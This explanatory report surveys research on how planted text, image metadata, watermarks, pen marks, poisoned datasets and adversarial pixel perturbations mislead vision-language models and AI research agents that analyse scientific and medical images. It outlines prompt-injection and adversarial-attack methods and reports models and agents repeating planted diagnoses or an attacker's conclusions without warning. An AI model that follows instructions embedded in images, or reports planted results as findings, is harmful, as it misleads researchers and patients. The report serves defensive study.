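# Manipulated scientific images and the AI tools that read them as data

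## What does it mean for software to accept a planted image as data?

Automated image analysis software turns an image into a measurement, a label or a description without a person reading the image first. Biologists use it to count cells and compare amounts of protein, hospitals use it to classify scans, and some researchers now hand a whole analysis to an AI system that opens the image files itself. The output is usually a number or a category, which goes into a spreadsheet, a statistical test and then a paper. Planted content is anything that someone puts into an image, its caption, its file or its dataset so that a reader, human or software, draws a false conclusion.

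Software accepts a planted image as data when it converts the image into an ordinary-looking result and that result enters the analysis. "Accepts" does not imply that the software judges the image. A program that measures brightness processes a forgery the same way it processes a genuine photograph, and it outputs only the measurement unless someone adds a separate check.

### From specimen to number

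*A biologist's guide to planning and performing quantitative bioimaging experiments* (Senft, Diaz-Rohrer and colleagues, 2023) divides an experiment into sample preparation, image acquisition, image analysis and data interpretation. A camera records the specimen as a grid of pixels, a program processes and reads the grid, and a researcher interprets the resulting value. The grid is already a table of numbers. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* (Miura and Nørrelykke, 2021) illustrates this with a table of two cells, which is also an image of two pixels. Raising the contrast of that image is the same as rewriting the cells.

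A Western blot is a standard laboratory test for a protein. The researcher separates the proteins in a sample by size, moves them onto a membrane and adds antibodies that make one chosen protein give off a signal. A camera records the signal as a band, and a stronger band should mean more protein. In a hypothetical blot, one lane holds treated cells and the other untreated cells, and a program measures the treated band at 120 and the untreated band at 40 on a scale from 0 to 255.

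*Misleading Westerns* (Butler, Paul and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program gets such values by subtracting the background and accounting for the area of each band. The researcher then divides each value by that of a loading control, a protein whose amount should not differ between the lanes, to correct for unequal amounts of material in the lanes. If the treated band reads 120, the untreated band reads 40, and the control reads 80 in both lanes, the result is (120/80) ÷ (40/80) = 3, and the paper will report that the treatment tripled the protein. Anyone who later pools that 3 with results from other studies does so without the image.

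### Three kinds of reader

The oldest tools for reading scientific images are programs built for one job each. Fiji, a free package that many biologists use, measures band intensities. Cellpose and StarDist are neural networks that outline cells and nuclei, a step known as segmentation. Other programs sort images into classes such as diseased and healthy. A program that measures bands does not process words, but it will count any letters inside the measured box as signal.

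A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. It can look at the blot and reply that the treated band is about three times as strong, but it may do so without measuring anything. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 161 laboratory-image questions that experienced life scientists had written and checked. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each answered 26.5% correctly. The best score on blots was 30.4%, and the team had generated at least some of those blots with scientific software. Claude Fable 5 has no score because its safety guardrails blocked most of the requests.

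Those figures come from models that only looked at the images. When Lau and colleagues let the models write code to crop, zoom and measure, Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 65.8%. A model working this way is close to being a research agent, an AI system that searches, retrieves data, runs analyses and writes up results with little supervision. In *Agentic-J*, Johanns, Moor and colleagues (2026) asked their agent, in plain language, to test whether a parasite's growth goes together with the death of the cell it infects. The agent aligned two sets of microscope images, measured red and green fluorescence in each parasite, turned the ratio into a growth index, matched parasites to nearby cell nuclei, and produced statistics and plots. It classified 88.89% of the parasites correctly but found only half of those in dying cells, which it recorded in its documentation.

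*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 16 image analyses rebuilt from published biological studies, running each agent on each task three times. The best agents scored 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1 on routine two-dimensional tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, no agent scored above 0.19 on a task that followed a structure through space and time, or above 0.05 on one that measured small spots in three dimensions. Scores differed by more than 0.2 between identical runs in 40% of agent–task pairs. Without the correct answer, neither the quality of the documented procedure nor the time spent distinguished a correct run from a wrong one. All the images were authentic, so these errors occurred without any manipulation, and on the harder tasks they were common enough that a planted result would not stand out.

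Some tools also rely on other tools to read images. In *MorphoOrgaAgent* (2026), a system for analysing organoids (miniature tissues grown in the laboratory), a segmentation module computes the measurements and a language model reasons over them without changing any number. This keeps the language model from inventing measurements, but it gives no protection if the image was false.

### Three ways the result goes wrong

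Suppose someone fades the untreated band in the blot file from 40 to 20. The program measures 120 and 20 and reports a sixfold increase. It has measured the false image correctly. A forger could get the same result by leaving both protein bands alone and fading the treated lane's loading control from 80 to 40, since (120/40) ÷ (40/80) is also 6. Repeating the measurement, even with better software, still gives 6. Only something outside the altered file, such as the original capture or a repeat of the experiment, can expose the forgery.

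Misperception is the reverse case, where the image is true but the model misreads it. In one VIALS question, models had to rank lanes by protein level. One lane measured 5% higher than another, but four of the ten models called them a tie. A threefold difference is far easier to see, so most models would probably get the direction of the example right, though the exact value of 3 would be harder. The models' own confidence ratings are little help, since accuracy in VIALS was at most 30% even on answers that a model rated as high-confidence.

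An attacker can deliberately cause misperception with an adversarial perturbation, a pixel change computed to alter a model's output and usually too small for people to notice. Vision-language models are vulnerable partly because the component that encodes the image often comes from earlier image models and inherits their weaknesses, as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains. The effect of a small pixel change depends heavily on the kind of software reading the image. If the attacker changes every pixel of the blot by at most 2 levels out of 255, a band's average can move by 2, and the background that the program subtracts can move by 2 the other way. The corrected bands therefore stay within 116 to 124 and 36 to 44, and the measured ratio stays between about 2.6 and 3.4. A neural network has no such bound, and a small change can flip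 its answer if the attacker has computed the right one.

In the remaining case, the tool takes its answer from text near the image. The bands still measure 120 and 40, but the caption gives a tenfold increase, and a vision-language model asked for the change answers "tenfold". Band-measuring software would still return 3. An agent's result depends on whether it measures the bands or copies the number from the caption, and a person who sees only the final table cannot tell which it did.

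The evidence suggests that a model that accepts a planted image as data can often read the image well enough. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), thirteen models rejected a false description of an image in 85.29% of cases when asked only whether it fitted. When the same kind of description was attached to a task, they got 32.45% of the tasks wrong, and still 27.61% of those where they had rejected the description when asked separately. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that in many such failures the model's intermediate layers favour the correct visual answer, and the text overrides it only in the later layers.

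How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the wording. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested models in April and May 2026 on pictures of deliberately odd scenes. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% correctly from the image alone and 7.9% when a false sentence came with it. On a subset of 100 pictures whose false sentences came from a different model, it scored 68.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the false sentence than with no text (52.3% against 8.6%), perhaps because the prompt containing the sentence also included wording that gave the image priority. None of these pictures was a blot or a micrograph, so the results establish that the failure exists but are a poor guide to how often it occurs in research images.

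### Who could plant content, and what they would gain

An author can alter the most, because the author controls the image, the caption, the file and the description of methods. The obvious gain is a stronger result, such as 6 where the experiment gave 3, or 3 where it gave nothing. An author might also target only the software, such as an AI reviewer (a model that writes or scores peer reviews), with a figure that looks normal to people.

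Third parties are people or companies outside the study whose material ends up in it, such as a contractor who prepares figures or a company that supplies reference images with its product. The contractor gains a satisfied customer, and the company gains a product that seems to work. Both have less control than an author, since they rarely choose the software or write the final caption.

An attacker can deceive researchers without ever meeting them by uploading manipulated data to a public repository. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) calls this indirect data poisoning. The attacker corrupts an existing open dataset, uploads the altered copy, and waits for other people's research agents to retrieve it. The paper models the motive on the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which set out to manufacture doubt about smoking and cancer. The attacker gains a set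 of apparently independent findings to point to, produced by honest scientists at their own expense. In 450 runs with three agents, the agents reached the attacker's conclusion without any warning or caveat in 49.56% of runs, and flagged the manipulation in 6%. The researchers kept the poisoned files in private repositories, and they describe the attack as "so far unobserved". A folder of blots with a misleading description file could reach an agent by the same route, but the datasets in the study were tables, so the 49.56% figure does not measure how often an agent would then misreport the blots.

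A person with access to the image files, such as a colleague, a technician at a shared microscope or an intruder on the server, can change pixels between capture and analysis. The author may then be the victim. If the saboteur fades the treated band from 120 to 40, the ratio becomes 1, so a real effect disappears and the laboratory drops the project. The saboteur might want to hold back a rival or protect an earlier result that the new blot contradicts.

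These people also differ in what they know about the program that reads the image. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker can see inside the model, and 36 of the 65 studies they tabulate assume that the attacker cannot. A colleague may know which program the laboratory runs, whereas an author who submits to a journal usually has to guess. The guess hardly matters for a forged band, because every program receives the same false pixels, but an attacker who uses a perturbation has to hope for transfer, meaning that a change computed on one model also works on another.

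### Accidents, honest errors and acceptable processing

Planted content differs from an accidental error in intent, even when both put the same wrong number in the table. Labels are often wrong by accident. For example, swapping "treated" and "untreated" on a blot turns a ratio of 3 into one third. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* gives the example of a radiologist whose preliminary notes contain an error, which an AI assistant may repeat instead of catching it on the X-ray. The software fails in the same way whether the false text was deliberate or accidental, so its output is not evidence of motive.

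Processing errors can be just as unintentional and harder to notice. Miura and Nørrelykke drew two spots with brightness 150 and 250, a ratio of 1.67, and blurred them slightly to resemble real data. They then used a standard automatic threshold to set the boundary of each spot. The measured values were 125.0 and 180.6, a ratio of 1.44. The threshold produced a larger outline around the brighter spot, so the region measured depended on the intensity being measured.

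Dividing a blot's signal by a loading control is valid only if the signal is directly proportional to the amount of protein, and Butler and colleagues found that it often is not. If every band in the example carried a constant extra 20 units of signal, the real amounts would be 100 and 20, and the true ratio would be 5. Strong bands can also saturate, so that more protein adds no signal. Bell (2016), in *Quantifying western blots*, warns about conclusions based on two control bands that look and measure the same. In a random search of more than 100 papers on uterine muscle that used measured blots, Butler and colleagues found only one that presented any data to validate the method.

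Miura and Nørrelykke list four requirements under which raising an image's contrast is generally acceptable: the purpose is to make a figure or to find the outlines of objects, nobody measures intensity afterwards, the change applies equally to all experimental conditions, and the paper states it. The example's arithmetic shows what these requirements protect against. The table treats each band as a uniform patch on a background of zero.

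| Change to the image | Treated band | Untreated band | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 3 |
| Multiply the whole image by 1.5 | 180 | 60 | 3 |
| Multiply the whole image by 4 (the scale stops at 255) | 255 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Apply a gamma correction of 0.5, a nonlinear brightening | 175 | 101 | 1.7 |
| Multiply only the treated band by 1.5 | 180 | 40 | 4.5 |

Multiplying the whole image by 1.5 is harmless, but multiplying it by 4 nearly halves the ratio even though both lanes are treated equally, so measurements should come from the unadjusted file. For images meant only for viewing, *Effective image visualization for publications* allows linear adjustment as long as key features and some background remain visible. It classes complete clipping of the bright end as misleading and requires an explanation for nonlinear changes such as gamma correction. The newer *IMAGE Statement*,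 a proposed reporting guideline for clinical images, likewise asks authors to report any processing and avoid manipulation that alters the scientific content.

The last row of the table matters most for judging people because it can come about in two ways. A forger may brighten one band on purpose, or an honest researcher may crop the lanes into separate files and apply automatic contrast to each, so that the software stretches their contrast by different amounts. The resulting pixels may be identical, and only the provenance, the record of where an image came from and what was done to it, can distinguish the two cases.

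Definitions of misconduct differ on whether it includes honest mistakes. Miura and Nørrelykke apply the word to any publication of mishandled image data, accidental or not. The US government's Office of Research Integrity kept a narrower definition in its rule for allegations received from 1 January 2026 (ORI, 2025). The rule covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research with federal public health funding and "does not include honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* gives the new definition of recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The rule therefore doesn't cover a researcher who stretched one lane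 by mistake. In most cases, it also doesn't cover a researcher who published a 6 that someone else had planted in the file, unless the researcher ignored a known reason to doubt the image.

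## Can words placed in an image override what it shows?

Yes, and in one test from April 2026 a single small word was enough. Vision-language models have to read the words in an image, since a blot without lane labels or a chart without axes means very little, but this also lets a false word override what the picture shows. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it is reading as an instruction or an answer. The text might be an instruction to report a healthy organ, or just the name of a wrong diagnosis, which the model repeats.

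### Why the model has no firm boundary

A programmer can pass whatever a user typed to database software as a value, and the software will never run it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent because a model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software splits the input, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the input as untrusted and train a model to give their own instructions priority. Both measures make a bad outcome less likely, but the software doesn't enforce either as a rule, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

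Images join the same sequence as the text. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models process a picture as patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each counted as one token, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. If a researcher uploads a blot of that size and asks how much the treatment raised the protein, the model gets the question, the caption and about 1,300 patches, a few of which contain lettering. The lettering could be a lane label from the author, a colleague's note or a sentence that a forger added. The patches don't record who wrote it or whether the researcher wants the model to obey it, use it as evidence or ignore it, so the model has to work that out from context.

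Words in a picture could mislead image models before chatbots accepted images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces these *typographic attacks* to Goh and colleagues, who stuck a handwritten label on an object and found that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions, classified the object as whatever the label said. Later work traced the effect to particular components in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder. The SCAM benchmark then tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with misleading text and found an average accuracy drop of 26%. Newer models often inherit such encoders, so a false word can override the picture either while the encoder turns it into tokens or later, when the language model weighs those tokens against everything else.

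### Instructions hidden in medical scans

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether a hidden instruction could make any of four models, all current in mid-2024, miss a cancer. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed, plainly visible cancers. They included liver scans (CT, MRI and ultrasound), photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. In 594 attacks, the researchers instructed the models to report a healthy organ, placing the instruction in the user's message, in the image beside the scan, or in another image sent just before it.

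| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The team defined attack success rate as the rise in missed lesions. GPT-4o scores 67% on this measure and Reka Core only 51%, even though Reka Core missed more lesions under attack. Reka Core had already missed so many without the attack that its rate had less room to rise. Other studies count an attack as successful whenever the model gives the attacker's answer, so rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

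An instruction in dark grey on black, which a person would easily overlook, worked about as well on GPT-4o and Reka Core as a conspicuous one. Claude 3 Opus had a miss rate of 69% with the conspicuous instruction and 14% with the faint one. The 14% is lower than the model's 35% miss rate with no injection, which gives an idea of how noisy results from 18 patients are. The team also tried adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor, which was given the same image, including the planted words, and told to look for malicious content. Neither this nor a reminder to act ethically helped with three of the four models. With the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder alone reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

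Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could measure missed cancers but not false alarms. The planted text was an instruction, of the same kind that authors can aim at an AI reviewer. Developers can at least try to train a model to distrust instructions in images, but a diagnosis written on its own is harder to treat as suspicious because it looks like an ordinary label.

### One wrong word

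Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested whether adding a wrong diagnosis to an image file changes how AI models read the image. They used 52 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions), 26 of harmless moles and 26 of invasive melanomas, all with diagnoses confirmed from tissue. In April 2026 they submitted each image to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the companies' ordinary web pages. Each model saw four versions of each image: unaltered, with the opposite diagnosis as one small word in a corner, with that word in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored alongside the pixels), and with both. The team asked every question three times. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy and the second is the model's average stated confidence out of 100.

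| Model | Unaltered | Word in corner | Word in metadata | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% / 69 | 0.0% / 71 | 0.6% / 66 | 0.0% / 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% / 87 | 0.0% / 89 | 0.0% / 87 | 0.0% / 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% / 72 | 1.9% / 78 | 0.0% / 75 | 0.0% / 82 |

The models' confidence barely changed, and where it did, it mostly rose. Their answers also became more consistent. Over three rounds, they contradicted themselves at least once on 15% to 25% of the unaltered images, but on at most 2% of the images with the planted word. Anyone who takes consistent answers as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the manipulated results more. The rest of the output showed little sign of the manipulation. Average accuracy on seven other details, such as the lesion's size, its place on the body and the patient's age, fell from 45.9% to 44.3%, and only the size estimates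 got measurably worse.

These results have three caveats. First, the models were hardly better than guessing even before the attack. On a set of 52 images split evenly between moles and melanomas, their majority answers got 30 to 33 right, while guessing would get about 26. Gemini called all 26 moles benign, but also 22 of the 26 melanomas. Second, the prompt forced a choice between benign and malignant, with no "unclear" option. Third, the attackers always knew the true diagnosis and planted its opposite. An attacker who had to guess would plant the correct word about half the time, so a model that always copied it would score about 50%, not much below its original score.

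The caveats don't affect the finding that all three models copied the word almost without exception. A model that always copies scores exactly 0% in this design, however well it can read a skin lesion. But the caveats do weaken the claim that the word *overrode* something the models had seen, since there is little sign that they had seen anything. A person who can't tell a mole from a melanoma would sensibly use a label too. Gemini is the most interesting case because the planted word reversed its majority answer on all 26 moles, despite its strong, perhaps uninformed, lean towards "benign".

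*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley et al., 2023) provides some evidence that words can override an image. Across 1,014 medical cases, even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced accuracy on cases that the models had previously got right from the image alone. The suggestion was in the accompanying text, not in the image itself, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, are now old.

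### The puzzle of the metadata

A word in the metadata took Claude Opus 4.7 from 62.2% to 0.6%. This is odd because Anthropic's guide, as it stood in November 2026, states that Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata from images passed to it".

Both could be true if the website handled the file in a way the guide doesn't describe, for instance by passing on a file name or opening the file with a separate tool. The test procedure might also have revealed the word. Güler and colleagues worked only through the web pages and make no claim about which field reached the models or how. Somebody could settle this by repeating the test through the programming interface, where the tester controls exactly what the model receives. Until then, there is good reason to suspect that things attached to a file can reach a model, but the result is weak evidence that Claude reads image metadata.

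With research images, the route is easier to explain. Microscope software writes details such as pixel size and colour channel names into its files, and an agent that opens a file by running code can print them as plain text. A sentence planted there would reach the model like any other text. A planted number might do more damage, even without prompt injection. For example, if the recorded width of square pixels is twice the true value, every cell's calculated area will be four times its real area.

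### Overlays on surgical video

The models could barely read skin lesions in the April test. Surgical video is a fairer test because some of the tasks are easy. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips and eight tasks, including spotting bleeding, finding a sponge left in the abdomen and grading the surgeon's skill. In the top right corner they placed a false result, styled as a status line from an automatic detection system, and varied how long it stayed on screen. They ran the tests in February 2026. The figures are the share of correct answers across all tasks.

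| Model | No overlay | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Longer exposure did more harm, but most of the harm had happened by the halfway point. Even a single frame did some harm. Most clips ran for 30 seconds at 25 frames a second, so that frame was one in 750, but models usually sample a video instead of reading every frame, so it may have made up a much larger share of what they received. The nearest equivalent in research is a time-lapse recording or a stack of microscope slices, where one annotated image could affect how a model reads the whole series. The study did not test this.

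Planted text can produce false findings as well as hide true ones. On ten clips showing bleeding, a status line denying it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.57. On ten clips without bleeding, a status line announcing it lowered the same model's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.20 and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 0.70 to 0.03. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues could not show that planted text produces false findings, because all their images contained cancer.

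Zhang and colleagues also tried two overlays that a surgical team might not notice. One imitated a readout from the operating equipment, and the other was red text a fifth of the usual size. These mostly misled the models less than the obvious overlay did. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 with the fake readout and 0.87 with the small text, compared with 0.77 with the obvious overlay. GPT-o4-mini-high scored 0.50 with both the fake readout and the obvious overlay. With ten clips and three repeats, a score of 0.93 means two wrong answers out of thirty, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

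Asking for reasoning had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues told the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, this raised Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. The models also got the intermediate judgements wrong, flow and quantity more than colour, and the team concludes that the overlay disrupts perception and not just the final decision. The errors don't quite show this, because a model that had already taken its verdict from the overlay could write the same wrong steps to match it. The layer-by-layer evidence in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* also fits a late override better than damaged perception.

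### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, circling a suspicious area or noting how many lymph nodes contain tumour. When the slide is scanned, the ink appears in the digital image. In *A pen mark is all you need*, a December 2024 preprint later published in *NEJM AI*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues studied how common these marks are in scanned slides and how they affect a model.

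Pen marks appeared on 11.6% of 3,795 slides examined in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive for cancer research. The share ranged from 0.9% of ovarian cancer slides to 32.8% of prostate cancer slides. Five German pathology institutes then checked their own recent cases and found marks on 18.1% of slides. Two thirds of those marks included readable text. Of the evidence in this area, the archive finding applies most directly to research images, because the archive is a research dataset.

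The experiments consisted of 3,888 observations of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in October and November 2024. The models had to judge how far a bowel tumour had grown, count the lymph nodes with tumour, or name the mutation behind a thyroid cancer. They saw each slide without a label, with a correct handwritten label and with a wrong one. Without labels, their average accuracy was 52% on tumour growth, 31% on lymph nodes and 64% on mutations. With a correct label, overall accuracy was 100% for both Claude models and 84% for GPT-4o. With a wrong label, it was 0% for all three. The wrong labels for tumour growth and lymph nodes were at least two steps from the correct answer.

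A watermark worked nearly as well. The team invented two cancer centres, one for ovarian and one for prostate cancer, and put each centre's logo on images of tissue from the other organ. Accuracy at naming the organ fell from 18–43% without a logo to 0–9% with one. A logo is much weaker evidence than a pathologist's note, since it indicates only where a slide came from.

The researchers also told the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels, which could be misleading. Even with this instruction, accuracy on wrongly labelled slides stayed at 6.5% or lower. On correctly labelled slides, the instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 91% to 100%. When the researchers asked the models to flag anything suspicious, the models flagged wrongly labelled slides more often than unlabelled ones on only one of the three tasks, the one on thyroid mutations.

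### Do better models, or closer looks, help?

Gemini 2.5 Pro held up better than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the surgical test and occasionally warned that the watermark didn't fit the video. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 300 questions where the image, the accompanying text and common knowledge each pointed to a different answer. Within one model family, larger models relied substantially less on the misleading text, but reliance on common knowledge was more persistent. Shown a drone with eight propellers, a model may still answer four because drones usually have four. A model used in a laboratory might similarly report the result that an experiment usually gives. However, the misleading text in these questions was in the prompt, not inside the picture.

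However, the newest models in any of these studies, which Güler and colleagues tested, copied the planted word almost every time. One explanation is that a model relies on text when it can't interpret the image well. Gemini 2.5 Pro found every instance of bleeding without an attack and kept most of that accuracy under attack. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the thyroid mutation correctly on 93% of unlabelled slides and 0% of slides with wrong labels, so being able to read an image doesn't guarantee that a model won't follow misleading text. None of these studies tested the explanation by giving the same current models easy and hard images with the same planted word, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since April.

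Letting an agent crop and zoom can make it easier to mislead with words in an image. In the laboratory-image tests by Lau and colleagues, models did far better once they could crop and zoom, but cropping also enlarges any words in the cropped area. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that diagnoses skin photographs in two ways. A search tool finds similar pictures in a reference collection and takes their majority diagnosis, and a vision-language model then gives its own answer with those pictures in view. The researchers wrote a faint false diagnosis across the lesion. When the software shrank the whole photograph before the search, the lettering was usually too small for the search tool to read, and both methods gave the same wrong answer in 35% of 344 test images. When the software cropped to the lesion first, that figure was 55%.

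This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between a tool and a model as confirmation. Faint text of the same size but with no diagnostic meaning barely affected the search tool, so the effect came from the meaning of the words, not the visual clutter. The agent also did worse under attack than the same models answering directly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cancers and on everything else) of 0.247 against 0.384. Both models were small open ones with about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But whatever the model's size, when there are only two possible answers, a tool and a model that are both wrong must agree.

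### Is trusting a label a mistake?

Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues concede that a handwritten label on a slide is more often right than wrong, so a model that uses it is following a sensible shortcut. Suppose a model reads a certain kind of slide correctly 60% of the time from the tissue alone, and 95% of the pen marks on those slides are correct. Copying the marks would raise its accuracy to 95%, so a developer who cared only about the score would want the model to copy them.

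When the model repeats the diagnosis written on a slide, its answer adds no information. If a research team uses that model to double-check the pathologists' diagnoses on marked slides, it will find nearly perfect agreement, including on the 5% where the pathologist was wrong. The team would then report that AI had independently confirmed the diagnoses, when the model had read them off the glass. Answers inked on test images can also inflate a model's published accuracy. Both problems can occur without anyone planting text to mislead the model.

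Some labels supply facts that the pixels can't, such as which lane held the treated cells, what length the scale bar represents, and which antibody the laboratory used. A model has to rely on these labels, as does a careful human reader, even when someone has swapped the lane names. Stripping all text from an image before analysis as a defence against misleading labels would therefore also remove information needed to interpret the image.

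Other labels state the result itself, such as "3×" printed over a band, an arrow marked "tumour" or a diagnosis in the corner. The picture can contradict these labels, and a model asked to measure or classify should be able to report the contradiction. A model should give the printed "3×" when asked to transcribe the figure, but a measurement when asked how much the protein rose. Both answers may be "about threefold", so the software needs to record whether the answer was read from the label or measured from the image.

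## Can changes too small to see alter what a model reads in an image?

Yes, although some of the changes that researchers call invisible are slightly visible. Unlike a planted word, which a person can read, an adversarial perturbation leaves the picture looking the same, or a little grainy, while the model answers as if it had received a different one. In 2026 a team at ETH Zurich fooled leading commercial models this way, using methods about ten years old. Programs for research images are vulnerable too, but researchers have attacked only some kinds of them.

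### How small changes add up

The attacker starts with an image x and looks for a change δ, one number per pixel, that solves this problem:

maximise J(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

J measures the attacker's success, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. Jain and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, where J rises as the answer gets further from the truth, from targeted ones, where J rises as the answer gets closer to one the attacker has chosen. The distinction matters for research because a targeted attack can produce a particular finding rather than just any error. Some papers give ε in grey levels out of 255 and others as a fraction of the brightness range, so 2/255 and 0.0078 are the same limit.

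The simplest model to attack multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight to the score, and nothing cancels out. With one million pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a change of 2/255 per pixel, the score moves by

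0.00784 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 7.8.

If the model converts scores into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, raising the score by 7.8 increases its confidence in a tumour from 2% to 98%.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and each pixel moves up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.00784 × 0.001 × √1,000,000 ≈ 0.008, a thousand times smaller than if they all added up. An average is just as resistant to small changes because its weights are all positive and add up to 1, which is why a 2-level change barely affected the band-measuring program.

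Close to any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum. The weights of that sum form the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a tiny change in each pixel. Software already computes gradients to adjust networks during training, and an attacker can use it to adjust the image instead. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again, each time pulling back any pixel that has passed the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, and most of the attacks below use it.

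### Why a change computed on one model works on another

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internal weights, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish for their main models. An attacker can instead send the model many slightly different images and keep the ones that work, or compute the change on a model that anyone can download and rely on it to work on the target model too.

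The weighted sum suggests why attacks transfer between models. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's at only 75% of pixels. The attacker's change moves the second score in the intended direction at 75% of pixels and in the opposite direction at 25%, so the score moves by (0.75 − 0.25) × 7.8 = 3.9. That is half the effect on the first model, even though the attacker knows nothing about the second. If the signs matched at only 50% of pixels, the second score would not move.

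The same small changes to an image often mislead two programs that start from the same image encoder. Few laboratories train an encoder from scratch, and many adapt a public one. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) tested for this shared weakness with SAM, a free model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. Changes computed using only the public SAM also misled models that developers had adapted from it, including one for medical images. So keeping an adapted model and its training data private may not protect a hospital or laboratory if the original model is public.

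Commercial companies don't disclose their encoders, but perturbations computed on public versions of CLIP often work on their models anyway. An experiment at ETH Zurich suggests why. Researchers started with random pixels and adjusted them until CLIP models matched the image to a phrase about Elon Musk smoking. A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words. The perturbation therefore seems to contain a faint version of the thing it imitates, and any model that recognises that thing may respond to it.

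### False perception in commercial models

That experiment comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a different study from the one on surgical video. The title refers to an attacker who passes off a falsehood as the honest judgement of a trusted AI. The team chose a source picture for people to see and a target that the model should interpret the picture as. They adjusted the source until several public CLIP models encoded it much like the target, usually changing no pixel by more than 8/255. They then gave the altered picture to commercial and other models that they had not used to compute the changes.

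In one test, the team perturbed eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, towards the phrase "fake news". They asked six models five times per picture whether it was real, for a total of 40 answers per model. In another test, they perturbed portraits of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, making 90 pictures. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the portrait test because these models refuse to name people.

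| Model | Photographs: answered "fake" | Portraits: named the attacker's choice | Portraits: failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | refuses | refuses |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
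| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses | refuses |

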